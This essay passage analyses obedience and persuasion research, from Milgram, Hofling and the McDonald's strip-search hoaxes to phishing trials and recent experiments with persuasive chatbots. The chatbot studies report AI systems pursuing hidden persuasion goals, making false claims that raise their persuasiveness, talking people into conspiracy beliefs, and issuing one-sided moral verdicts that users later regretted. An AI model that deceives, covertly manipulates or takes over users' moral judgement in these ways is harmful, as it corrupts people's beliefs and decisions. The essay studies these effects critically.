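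People may have obeyed because they committed themselves in small steps, which is the explanation closest to the foot-in-the-door technique. Someone who has just given 285 volts has little reason to object to 300 in particular. No single switch requires a moral decision, so deliberation may never begin, or may begin only when stopping would mean admitting that the previous shocks were wrong too. Milgram noted that the conflict arose within minutes and left little time for reflection.

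The gradual steps can't fully explain obedience, because the switches rose by the same 15 volts in versions where 10% of people obeyed and in versions where 92.5% did. In the 1963 study, 11 of the 14 people who refused did so within three switches of the first pounding on the wall. In Dominic Packer's 2008 analysis of eight other versions, refusals were most common at 150 volts, when the learner first demanded to be released. These people apparently stopped because they had a new moral reason to, which is evidence that they were responding to moral reasons, though most of the others did so too late or not at all.

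Many participants may have obeyed for a simpler reason, to avoid telling a stern experimenter to his face that he was doing something terrible. Grzyb and Dolinski cite a comparison by Raphaël Künstler in which obedience averaged about 11% in versions where people could stop without confronting the experimenter and 55% in versions where they couldn't. This would explain why participants lied to the experimenter over the telephone, and why so many protested and then carried on. They had deliberated well enough to know that they should stop, but lacked a way to do so without making a scene.

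These explanations can all be true, and different ones probably applied to different participants in Milgram's experiment. They matter for responsibility as well as for psychology. *Shock Treatment* (2015), Haslam, Reicher and Kathryn Millard's restaging of the experiment, opens with the former US Army interrogator Tony Lagouranis, whose therapist brought up Milgram to relieve his guilt about the war. Lagouranis recalled that she made it sound as if people in that position had no choice, "and I knew that was wrong".

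### Nurses and telephone orders

In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues tested obedience among nurses during their ordinary work. An unknown "Dr. Smith" telephoned 22 nurses, each working alone on a ward at night, and asked them to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. He said he would sign the order when he arrived. The label listed a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams, the drug wasn't on the ward's approved list, and hospital rules forbade telephone orders from strangers. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give the pills, which were harmless, before an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the situation to 12 other nurses and 21 nursing students, 10 of the nurses and all the students said they would not have given the drug.

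Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson got almost the opposite result in 1977. Their caller ordered 30 milligrams of Valium, about three times the usual dose, and only 2 of 18 nurses were ready to give it as ordered.

In Hofling's experiment 21 of 22 nurses complied with the doctor's order, compared with 2 of 18 in Rank and Jacobson's. That gap is far too large to be chance, but the experiments differed in several ways. Astroten was fictitious, so Hofling's nurses could judge the dose only by the label, whereas any nurse in 1977 knew what an overdose of Valium could do. The later nurses could also talk to colleagues, while Hofling's were alone. In the eleven years between the experiments, nurses had become readier to question doctors, and hospitals more worried about lawsuits. Because all these things changed at once, nobody can say how much each contributed. Rank and Jacobson's caller also used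 the name of a real doctor at the hospital, but that should have made nurses more trusting, so it can't explain the refusals.

Knowledge and colleagues seem the most likely explanations. A nurse who knows the drug can judge the order for herself, and one who is unsure can ask someone. Milgram's participants had neither advantage, since few of them knew what a psychologist was entitled to demand, and they could ask only the experimenter. It is also unfair to call all of Hofling's nurses thoughtless, since it is generally sensible for nurses to trust doctors, who usually know more about unfamiliar drugs. Their mistake was to trust an unverified caller, and hoax callers who pose as officials rely on people making the same mistake.

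### Majority pressure from people and machines

People can also go along with others who give no orders. In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines matched another in length, after several confederates all gave the same wrong answer. Participants agreed with the confederates about a third of the time, although people who answered alone rarely made mistakes. One ally who gave the right answer greatly reduced this conformity.

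A majority's opinion is usually some evidence about the length of a line, and it may be evidence about a moral question too. But people also conform to avoid standing out, whether or not the majority is right. In 2013 Payel Kundu and Denise Cummins adapted Asch's method to moral dilemmas and found that confederates could shift people's judgements about what was permissible.

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) compared how a human majority and an AI system influence moral judgments. The researchers, who work at the Russian bank Sberbank, gave 165 people 18 dilemmas similar to the trolley problem. A control group answered without outside influence. Participants in a second group each joined a video call with six confederates, who all gave the same scripted answer to each dilemma, and the participant always spoke third from last. Two more groups heard what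 they believed was an autonomous AI system but was actually a confederate playing recordings in a synthetic voice. One of these groups heard only the answers, and the other also heard a sentence or two of moral reasoning. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the scripted answers went against what most people consider right.

The AI that gave reasons for its answers swayed people considerably more than the one that didn't (d = 0.80). It had about as much influence as the human majority, and the small difference between them could be chance (d = 0.22). In interviews, people who heard only the answers tended to dismiss the AI as badly trained or, in one participant's words, "a soulless machine". Several who heard its reasons thought it knew more about ethics than they did.

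Participants also wrote their answers down privately. In the human group, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% in the group that heard the AI's reasons and 0.8% in the group that heard only its answers. Much of the agreement with the human majority was evidently insincere. One participant explained why the AI didn't have this effect: "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

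Venerina and colleagues conclude that the AI's explanations changed people's moral judgements, while the human majority mostly changed what they said. That is plausible, but the experiment can't show that the AI itself made the difference. The human confederates never gave reasons, so the AI may have persuaded people simply because it offered an argument. The researchers also didn't check whether any judgement lasted beyond the session. Their scoring is confusing too. They say the reference answers came from the control group and treat closeness to those answers as conformity, but they wrote the script to oppose the control group's views. Presumably they measured closeness to the script.

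Whether the people who changed their minds were manipulated depends on the reasons they heard. One recording said that an option "preserves more lives", which is relevant in a trolley problem, and someone persuaded by it may have deliberated well. But the script fixed the answer first and supplied the reason afterwards, so participants heard reasons for only one side. An experiment could separate the influence of the reason from that of the speaker by having human confederates read out the same explanations, and by giving some participants equally brief reasons for the opposite answer. If people followed whichever side the voice took, the explanation would have worked more as a cue to trust the speaker than as a reason.

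## Persuasion experiments with human and AI persuaders

American political campaigns spend heavily on changing voters' minds, and mostly fail. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments, nine of them their own, in which campaigns contacted some randomly chosen voters and not others. For general elections, their best estimate of the effect of contact on people's choice of candidate was zero. Contact months before an election sometimes changed what voters told pollsters, but the change had faded by election day.

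In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people evolved to be wary because, if listeners believed whatever they heard, speakers would exploit them until listening stopped being worthwhile. He thinks people respond to most attempts at influence by comparing the message with what they already believe, considering whether its source is competent and means well, and changing their minds if the arguments are good enough. In his view, people go wrong more often by rejecting true messages than by accepting false ones.

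If he is right, people have a low slip rate partly because they are stubborn. The campaign experiments can't show how much of the low rate is due to stubbornness, since they didn't vary the quality of the reasons. Most voters in a general election have also heard the case for each party many times, and a leaflet that repeats it gives them no reason to change.

People can be more open on less familiar questions. In a 2016 experiment with 501 voters in Miami, Broockman and Kalla had canvassers spend about ten minutes talking to people at their doors about prejudice against transgender people. The canvassers asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. The conversations reduced prejudice for at least three months. The method works through feeling, but the feeling seems relevant, as with the Golden Rule.

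### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Chatbots change political opinions far more than leaflets do, at least when researchers pay people to talk to them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. In the average condition, final agreement was 9.4 points higher than in a control group.

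The most effective instruction, to use facts and evidence, produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Models told to imitate Broockman and Kalla's canvassing, or to appeal to the listener's moral values, did worse than that basic instruction. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Training had a larger effect in open-source models, which gained 2.3 points when a second model picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 candidates.

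Changes that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' factual claims were accurate, but when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. A model that makes more claims in a conversation may run out of accurate ones. Lying didn't seem to help, since a model told to make up information was no more persuasive than one told to use facts.

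These averages understate what a determined persuader could do. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining the most effective model, instructions and training could shift opinions by 15.9 points overall and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. This comes closer to testing worst-case robustness than the campaign experiments do, but they tested only a few strategies, and no model tried to exploit a particular person's weaknesses.

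Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, found smaller effects on people's choice of candidate in a national election, which is harder to change. In an experiment with about 2,300 people before the 2024 US election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. The models again relied mainly on facts and evidence, and those arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so these shifts didn't depend on hiding the attempt.

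### Debaters, canvassers and the number of claims

A chatbot might persuade people better than a leaflet merely because it can hold a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000.

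| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with a non-political chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human message length and speed | about 10 points |
| AI without limits | about 13 points |

The coached debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but they improved only slightly, and the improvement could be due to chance. Limiting the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent after a delay of about a minute and a half, removed its advantage over the coached debaters and cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation.

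The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across the human and AI conditions. This doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people, because the limits on the AI also changed message length and speed. Long messages that arrive instantly may leave less time to think of objections. But if people had accepted the AI's arguments only because they had no time to examine them, its effect should have faded faster than that of human persuaders, and it didn't. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

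Listeners' failure to notice false claims is more worrying for robustness. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt that their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). Listeners appear to have been responding to what looked like reasons. Many of the claims were true and relevant, but listeners couldn't distinguish those from false ones during 15 minutes of typing. They therefore accepted bad reasons about as readily as good ones, and the quality of their conclusions depended on the persuader's honesty.

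Nobody can check a statistic about housing or immigration just by thinking about it, so it would be unfair to blame deliberation alone for this. A person who accepts an unfamiliar figure from a partner who seems well informed is taking the same kind of risk as Hofling's nurses, who trusted a doctor they had never met. Deceivers can exploit this trust because it is usually sensible.

### From opinions to signatures

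Facts seem to matter less when the aim is to get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which chatbots encouraged people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. People counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

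The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at producing signatures, which it raised by 16.2 points. Escalating commitment, a relative of the foot-in-the-door technique, raised signatures by 20.6 points. A model free to combine all the strategies did best, raising them by 23.7 points. In both experiments, a conversation type's effect on attitudes was unrelated to its effect on signatures.

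Attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who did. Chatbots apparently got sympathetic people to sign when they otherwise wouldn't have got round to it, much as a first small request gets people to do more for causes they approve of. The 19.7-point increase in signing is therefore not the share of people whose moral judgement gave way.

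### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

The researchers in these experiments paid people to discuss a particular political issue with a chatbot, an advantage few campaigns have. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead built a general-purpose chatbot, paid 3,160 people to use it regularly, and let them choose what to talk about. For eight weeks, some participants used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally.

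Hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary version of the chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the hidden campaign would have changed about 1 vote in 100, and the open conversation about 21 in 100.

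Much of the difference came from lack of opportunity. The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in the hidden persuasion group never saw it mentioned. But lack of opportunity can't explain all of it, because even among people who received the message, the estimated effect was only 0.068. A typical mention was about 54 words long, compared with 212 words about basic income in the open conversation, so it contained few reasons, good or bad.

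If manipulation is defined as hidden influence, the manipulative chatbot was the one that barely worked. Participants in the hidden persuasion group were also slightly more likely to think that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. The experiment is reassuring about this kind of covert campaign, but the chatbot's instructions were deliberately restrained, and someone less concerned about detection could have it raise the subject more often.

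These experiments explain how campaigns can have almost no effect while chatbots have a large one. People rarely give political messages much attention, but when they do, many change their minds. This inattention protects voters from bad arguments, but it isn't part of how they deliberate, and it ends when they discuss a question with a chatbot.

### Moral judgements after talking to a chatbot

Chatbots can shift moral verdicts as well as political opinions, although a verdict on a short story seems to depend less on facts that a persuader can supply. In an early experiment from 2023, Sebastian Krügel and colleagues showed 767 Americans advice that ChatGPT had written about the trolley problem. The chatbot had sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes against it. People's verdicts moved towards whichever advice they had read, even when they knew that it came from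 a chatbot, and most said that it hadn't influenced them. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since the model is long out of date and people read a fixed paragraph instead of having a conversation.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make a much stronger claim in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. In their experiment, 53 people in Hong Kong rated eight mildly immoral acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a scale from 1 to 9. After four of the ratings, participants spent five minutes discussing the act with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their judgement. It argued for leniency if they had rated the act above 5 and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. After the other four ratings, they chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

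The average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.1 when the chatbot argued for leniency, and rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when it argued for strictness. Teng and colleagues report effect sizes of d = 0.74 and 1.58, which rose to 1.04 and more than 2 after two weeks. Ratings didn't change after the neutral chats.

These effect sizes look too large. Using the paper's figures, dividing each difference by the pooled standard deviation of the two sets of ratings gives about 0.45 for leniency and 0.95 for strictness immediately after the chat, and 0.53 and 0.95 two weeks later. The paper's test found no significant difference between the ratings at those two times, so the results are better evidence that the effect lasted than that it grew. The strictness result comes from only 26 people, because the others had not rated any suitable act below 5 or did not complete the follow-up.

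A more basic problem with the design is that each person's first rating determined the direction of persuasion. Suppose someone would usually rate the manager's favouritism 6 but happens to choose 8 the first time. The chatbot then argues for leniency, and the second rating is likely to be lower whatever the chatbot says. This regression to the mean would move ratings towards the middle from both ends of the scale. The unchanged average in the neutral chats doesn't rule it out, because high ratings could fall and low ones rise without changing the average. Teng and colleagues say further analyses excluded this explanation, but choosing the direction at random would have been a cleaner solution.

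Because the comparison was with chats about cats and dogs, the study also can't separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of thinking about the case for five minutes. The researchers chose acts that people in a pilot study had judged moderately immoral with only middling confidence, so "foundational moral values" overstates what changed. They infer that participants were unaware of the influence because participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, but this is less direct than asking whether they had noticed it.

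The secret goal makes the experiment look like manipulation, but the results don't show whether it was. The chatbot always argued for the side people had neglected. Someone who had judged a teacher harshly for hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler might reasonably move half a point after hearing arguments in the teacher's defence. The study didn't compare good arguments with bad ones, which researchers would have to do to tell whether people were responding to reasons.

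### Counterarguments and moral theories

In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) used the same arguments for everyone. In Japan, 56 young adults and 74 people aged 65 or over judged whether it was appropriate to sacrifice one person to save five, either by pulling a switch or by pushing a man off a footbridge. They then watched a video of ChatGPT producing a case against their answer from five perspectives, read the case aloud, and judged again. In the switch dilemma, 32% reversed their verdict, as did 37% in the footbridge dilemma.

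This result is striking because none of the students in Royzman's interviews stopped condemning Julie and Mark after hearing that no harm had occurred. Framing experiments have also barely changed the verdict on pushing the man. An argument seems to have changed people's minds even though irrelevant changes mostly did not, as we would expect if people respond to reasons. The people who changed their minds also tended to have found the question difficult and, in the switch dilemma, to have been less confident, either of which is a good reason to reconsider. General trust in AI made no detectable difference.

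However, the experiment had no control group, so some people might have reversed their verdicts even without a counterargument. An experimenter also reminded them of their first answer and immediately had them read out a case against it, which hints that they should reconsider. Among older adults, those who scored lower on cognitive tests were more likely to reverse their footbridge verdict, perhaps because they found it harder to think of replies. Tamura and colleagues mention a suggestion by Ethan Landes and colleagues that people check an AI's moral reasoning for obvious mistakes and accept it as good enough if they find none. Someone who does this would reject a terrible argument but have little protection against a competent one for either side.

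The best-designed of these moral experiments is Lyu, Kim and colleagues' *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026). It randomly assigned 124 people to discuss 20 dilemmas with one of two chatbots. One always reasoned from moral rules, such as the rule against killing, and the other always reasoned about which outcome was best overall. Because the direction of persuasion was random, regression to the mean can't explain a difference between the groups.

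Lyu and colleagues measured people's sensitivity to outcomes separately from their adherence to rules, using dilemmas in which a harmful act brings either a small or a large benefit. Let a be the share of harmful acts a person condemns when the benefit is small, and b the share they condemn when it is large. Their sensitivity to outcomes is U = a − b, and their adherence to rules is D = b ÷ (1 − U). Someone who condemns 90% of the acts with a small benefit and 60% of those with a large one has U = 0.3 and D = 0.86. If they later condemn only 40% of the acts with a large benefit, U rises to 0.5, while D falls only slightly, to 0.8.

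After the conversations, each group scored higher than the other on the tendency its chatbot had promoted, by d = 0.90 for rules and 0.98 for outcomes. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. Neither chatbot significantly weakened the tendency it didn't promote. People who talked to the outcome-based chatbot gave more weight to consequences but not clearly less to rules, which looks more like adding a reason than abandoning one.

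Participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, though, so some may have remembered their answers instead of adopting a more general outlook. Lyu and colleagues report that in a second experiment the shifts carried over to people's views on social and political policies, which suggests that memory does not fully explain them. Even if every argument was sound, each person heard arguments from only one school of moral philosophy. Whoever picked the chatbot's theory therefore decided which reasons people would take up, and a reader could not detect this influence from any single sentence in the conversation.

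### Correcting false beliefs and creating them

Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, so a change of view on one can't show whether a person has moved closer to the truth. Conspiracy theories provide a clearer test. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 then answered that evidence point by point. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99% of a sample of the model's claims as true. Velez and colleagues cite an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials of such conversations.

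This is probably the best evidence of uptake in the persuasion literature. Conspiracy believers, whom many people regard as beyond the reach of argument, shifted their views when given specific and accurate answers to their own evidence. Unlike most opponents, the chatbot could address the details of each theory, and its replies stayed patient.

A later study by Costello and others, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), found that chatbots can also increase people's belief in conspiracy theories when told to mislead them. The chatbots were much less able to do this when told to use only accurate information. The misled participants therefore seem to have been responding to evidence, much of it false. Misleading people with false evidence is manipulation on the trickery account.

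However, very large changes of belief were more common when the chatbot argued against a conspiracy theory than when it argued for one. When researchers corrected the false claims immediately afterwards, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. Correcting a deception reduces its lasting damage, but a person misled in a private conversation may never hear the correction.

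### Labels and warnings

Knowing that the persuader is an AI makes little difference. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a written argument for a policy. They told some that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The arguments raised support by 9.7 points on average, with no significant difference between the three groups.

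Knowing the persuader's purpose matters more. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot promoting one of 60 policies.

| What people saw | Shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| Label saying that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's goal and instructions | 6.3 points |

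The plain label had no effect on persuasion, probably because almost everyone already knew they were talking to a chatbot. The fuller disclosure told people which position the chatbot would argue for and that it had instructions to conceal its aim. People who read the fuller disclosure argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative.

A general warning can make people less susceptible to AI persuasion. Orchinik and Rand's *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants were told that language models can have instructions to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. This warning reduced the change in attitudes by about 48%. Also telling participants which side the model would take made no detectable difference. Training may help too. *Train Yourself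 as an LLM* (2026) reports that a 15-minute exercise in which people played the part of a language model in training lowered their odds of being persuaded.

Warnings do not always protect people from persuasion. Teng and colleagues cite a study in which a biased AI writing assistant shifted its users' opinions on social issues even when the researchers had warned them of the bias. Like the people who wrote essays against their own views in the cognitive dissonance experiments, these users helped produce the argument that moved them. The chatbot in Lin's study also persuaded participants even though they knew it would try to.

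Halving persuasion is an improvement only if it removes the bad persuasion. A warning that made people discount every argument equally would halve both the slip rate and the uptake rate, making them harder to manipulate but also harder to correct. The discerning judge from the earlier example would go from 5 slips and 70 good changes to 2.5 and 35, and the gap between the two rates would shrink from 65 points to 32.5.

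Still, some discounting is reasonable. An advocate who picks only the favourable facts gives weaker evidence than a neutral adviser who reports the same ones, so a person who learns that a chatbot is an advocate should find its case less convincing. Neither experiment on warnings shows whether people discounted weak arguments more than strong ones. Orchinik and Rand found that their warning didn't significantly reduce trust in AI generally, which is a good sign, but they call for research on making people more discerning, not just more sceptical. An experiment could give the same warning to people before they talked to an honest chatbot or a deceptive one. If the warning worked as it should, it would reduce the deceptive chatbot's influence much more than the honest one's.

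## Evidence from hoax calls, phishing and chatbot logs

People in persuasion experiments know they are in a study, and they usually lose nothing if a chatbot misleads them. In everyday life, a deceived person can lose money or a relationship, or seriously harm someone else, and an experimenter's presence cannot explain their behaviour. But cases from outside the laboratory are weaker evidence about causes, because nobody chose at random which restaurants would receive hoax calls, and court files, news reports and chatbot logs contain only what someone recorded.

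### Hoax calls to restaurants

Between 1994 and 2004, a caller posing as a police officer persuaded staff at American fast food restaurants to strip-search colleagues. *McDonald's Corporation v. Ogborn* (2009), a Kentucky Court of Appeals decision, describes one case in detail. On 9 April 2004, the caller told Donna Summers, an assistant manager at the McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, that an employee had stolen something. Summers thought his description fitted Louise Ogborn, who was 18. Ogborn spent more than three hours in an office without her clothes, objecting and asking to leave. Summers's fiancé, who didn't work there, guarded her for nearly two of those hours and sexually assaulted her while following the caller's instructions.

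Two other people at the restaurant reacted differently. A cook, Jason Bradley, spoke to the caller, told Summers that the situation was unacceptable, and went back to work. His moral judgement was sound and he acted on it himself, but he took no further action, and the worst of the abuse came after he left. Later a maintenance worker, Tom Simms, took the telephone, and he and several colleagues eventually decided that the call was a fraud.

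Court records establish what happened to Ogborn and show that the hoax succeeded more than thirty times at McDonald's restaurants alone. The Eleventh Circuit's decision in *Catalano v. McDonald's Corporation* (2006) confirms that staff in Hinesville, Georgia, strip-searched a woman on a hoax caller's instructions. The records don't establish who made the calls. Prosecutors charged a Florida security guard they suspected of making the Mount Washington call, but he was acquitted.

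They are also a poor guide to why people complied. The expert witnesses in Kentucky all blamed a strong human instinct to obey perceived authority, but Bradley presumably had the same instinct. The appeal judges also said the evidence supported a finding that training or a warning would have prevented further hoaxes. They were deciding only whether a jury could reasonably reach that conclusion, so their ruling doesn't show how well warnings work.

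It is hard to estimate how common such compliance is, because few people had any reason to record the calls that failed. Deseret News' *Restaurant falls for strip search prank* (2003) describes a police report on three Applebee's restaurants in the Salt Lake City area. Staff at one obeyed the caller, while staff at the other two dismissed him. A sheriff's deputy told the newspaper that the hoax worked more often than not, but police seldom hear about calls that staff dismiss.

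Some successful calls also went unrecorded. A private investigator quoted in CBS News' *Strip-Search Hoaxer* had used lawsuits, newspapers and police to document about 70 calls, but restaurant officials were often too embarrassed to publicize what had happened. If all 70 calls succeeded, the caller made about 210 calls at a success rate of one in three, or 3,500 at a rate of one in fifty. At the lower rate, nearly everyone who answered resisted him.

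Even at the lower rate of one success in fifty, a caller who telephones 100 restaurants has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The hoaxes are therefore good evidence that worst-case robustness is poor, at least among some people in some workplaces, but almost no evidence about average robustness.

The hoax calls also remove one of the doubts about Milgram's experiments, since the staff could see that the victim was real and distressed. But Milgram's experimenter had no power to punish anyone, whereas the caller in Utah threatened the staff with arrest. McDonald's had also trained its employees to cooperate with the police, which is normally good advice. The staff complied because of both trickery and pressure, and their compliance doesn't show that they thought the searches were right.

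People who dealt with the cases disagreed about how far to blame the managers. A Massachusetts police sergeant told CBS News that managers there would not face charges because the police saw them as victims too. An Arizona sheriff called managers who fell for the hoax "ignorant" and was willing to see them charged. The Kentucky jury awarded damages to Summers as well as to Ogborn.

### Training people to resist

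Researchers can test whether a warning helps by using less harmful requests. In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment* (Bullee, Montoya and colleagues, 2015), 31 people visited the offices of 118 employees and asked them to hand over their office keys. Half the employees, chosen at random, had already received information about this kind of deception and how to counter it. Of the employees who had received the information, 37.0% gave up their keys, compared with 62.5% of the others.

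That is a large benefit, although with so few people the true difference could plausibly be from about 8 to 43 percentage points. Half the visitors used authority to persuade, and it made no significant difference. Around half of the employees handed over their keys, so many people evidently comply with a stranger without feeling under orders, perhaps just out of ordinary helpfulness.

In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, Bullée, Montoya and colleagues telephoned 48 employees and asked them to install software from an untrusted website. Of those who had not been warned, 46% did so. The University of Twente's summary of Bullée's doctoral research, *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017), gives slightly different figures, 40% without information and 17% with it. It also reports that the benefit shrank as the time between the information and the attempt increased. According to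 Koning and Bullee, a 2020 meta-analysis of 19 studies with 23,146 participants found that such education had a medium effect overall, but some programmes had no effect or made people more vulnerable.

The results are much less encouraging for phishing, in which deceptive emails try to get people to click on a harmful link or reveal a password. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. The hospital randomly assigned employees to five groups, and each employee received one imitation phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. In four groups, anyone who clicked on the link saw a training page, and each group had a different kind of training. In the fifth, people who clicked saw only an error message.

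On average, the untrained group clicked on about 14% of the emails, and the trained groups' rate was 1.7 percentage points lower. The choice of email mattered far more, since 1.8% of recipients fell for the least effective one and 30.8% for the most effective. Employees also had to take a general security course every year, and those who had just completed it clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months before.

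Almost 10% of the employees clicked in the first month, and 56% had clicked at least once by the eighth. If everyone had been equally likely to click on any given email, about two thirds would have done so. The actual figure is somewhat lower, so some employees were more careful than others, but it wasn't only a few gullible people who clicked. A test of robustness that ended after the first month would have missed most of the people who eventually clicked.

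The hospital's training had little chance of working because most people never studied it. Only those who clicked saw the training page, more than half of visits lasted less than 10 seconds, and people completed the training in fewer than a quarter of cases. Those who finished an interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but people who finish training may be more careful anyway. In the office key experiment, by contrast, everyone in the trained group received the information before the visitor came. The two results are compatible if information helps people who take it in shortly before they need it, and if most workplace training doesn't get people to do that.

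Training may even make people more likely to click. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) reports a 15-month trial at another large company, in which 801 of the people offered voluntary training after clicking later clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 of those not offered it. The reason is uncertain, but people who saw the training page may have thought the company had protected them from a real attack. Ho and colleagues also cite a later experiment by the same team, in which training worked no better than emails warning of the consequences of another failure. If so, training may help mainly by reminding people to be alert, rather than by teaching them to reason better about what they read.

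Alertness to manipulation fades. Ho and colleagues review studies in which the benefits of a security course disappeared within one to five months. Orchinik and Rand's warning about AI persuasion roughly halved the persuasion's effect, but people who read such a warning once may no longer benefit months later.

All these trials measured how often people fell for a deception. They didn't test whether trained employees also ignored genuine emails or refused to give their keys to a colleague with a good reason to ask. Clicking on a link is also rarely a moral decision, and many people probably do it without deliberating at all. The trials therefore show how often a deceiver can bypass people's reasoning, but not how well that reasoning works once it starts.

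### Asking a chatbot for a verdict

People sometimes hand over their judgement willingly, even when no one is deceiving them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't truly their own, or act against their values. Both lead authors were at Anthropic.

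To protect users' privacy, language models read the conversations. One model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For value judgements, "moderate" meant that the user regularly treated Claude as the arbiter of right and wrong, and "severe" meant that they systematically left moral judgement to it. In a check, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

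| What the conversation could distort | Severe risk | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | between 0.01% and 0.1% | none found |
| Actions | between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but 0.076% of 100 million conversations a day would be 76,000. Risk also varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

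In the moral cases, users typically described a conflict, often with a partner, and asked questions such as "am I wrong?" Claude labelled absent people "toxic" or "narcissistic", assigned blame in percentages, or told users to end the relationship, and users rarely objected.

Little of this is manipulation in the usual sense, because the users asked for these verdicts. Their deliberation was not necessarily bad either. Asking an outsider about a quarrel is a normal way to check one's own view, and if a partner is abusive, an outsider who points it out has given a relevant reason to leave. On the rating scale, a confident verdict counts as a risk whether or not it is correct. The concern is stronger where Claude judged someone's character after hearing only one side, and the user accepted the judgement without giving reasons of their own.

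We can't tell from the logs which of these was happening, because they don't record what users valued beforehand, whether they talked to a friend before acting, or what they did next. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they could detect a distorted value judgement only if the user recognized it and mentioned it before the conversation ended. Finding none is therefore almost no evidence that none occurred. A user who had adopted Claude's moral view without noticing would have had nothing to report, like the volunteers in the park who defended reversed answers.

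Some users later regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted. They wrote things like "it wasn't me" or said they should have trusted their intuition.

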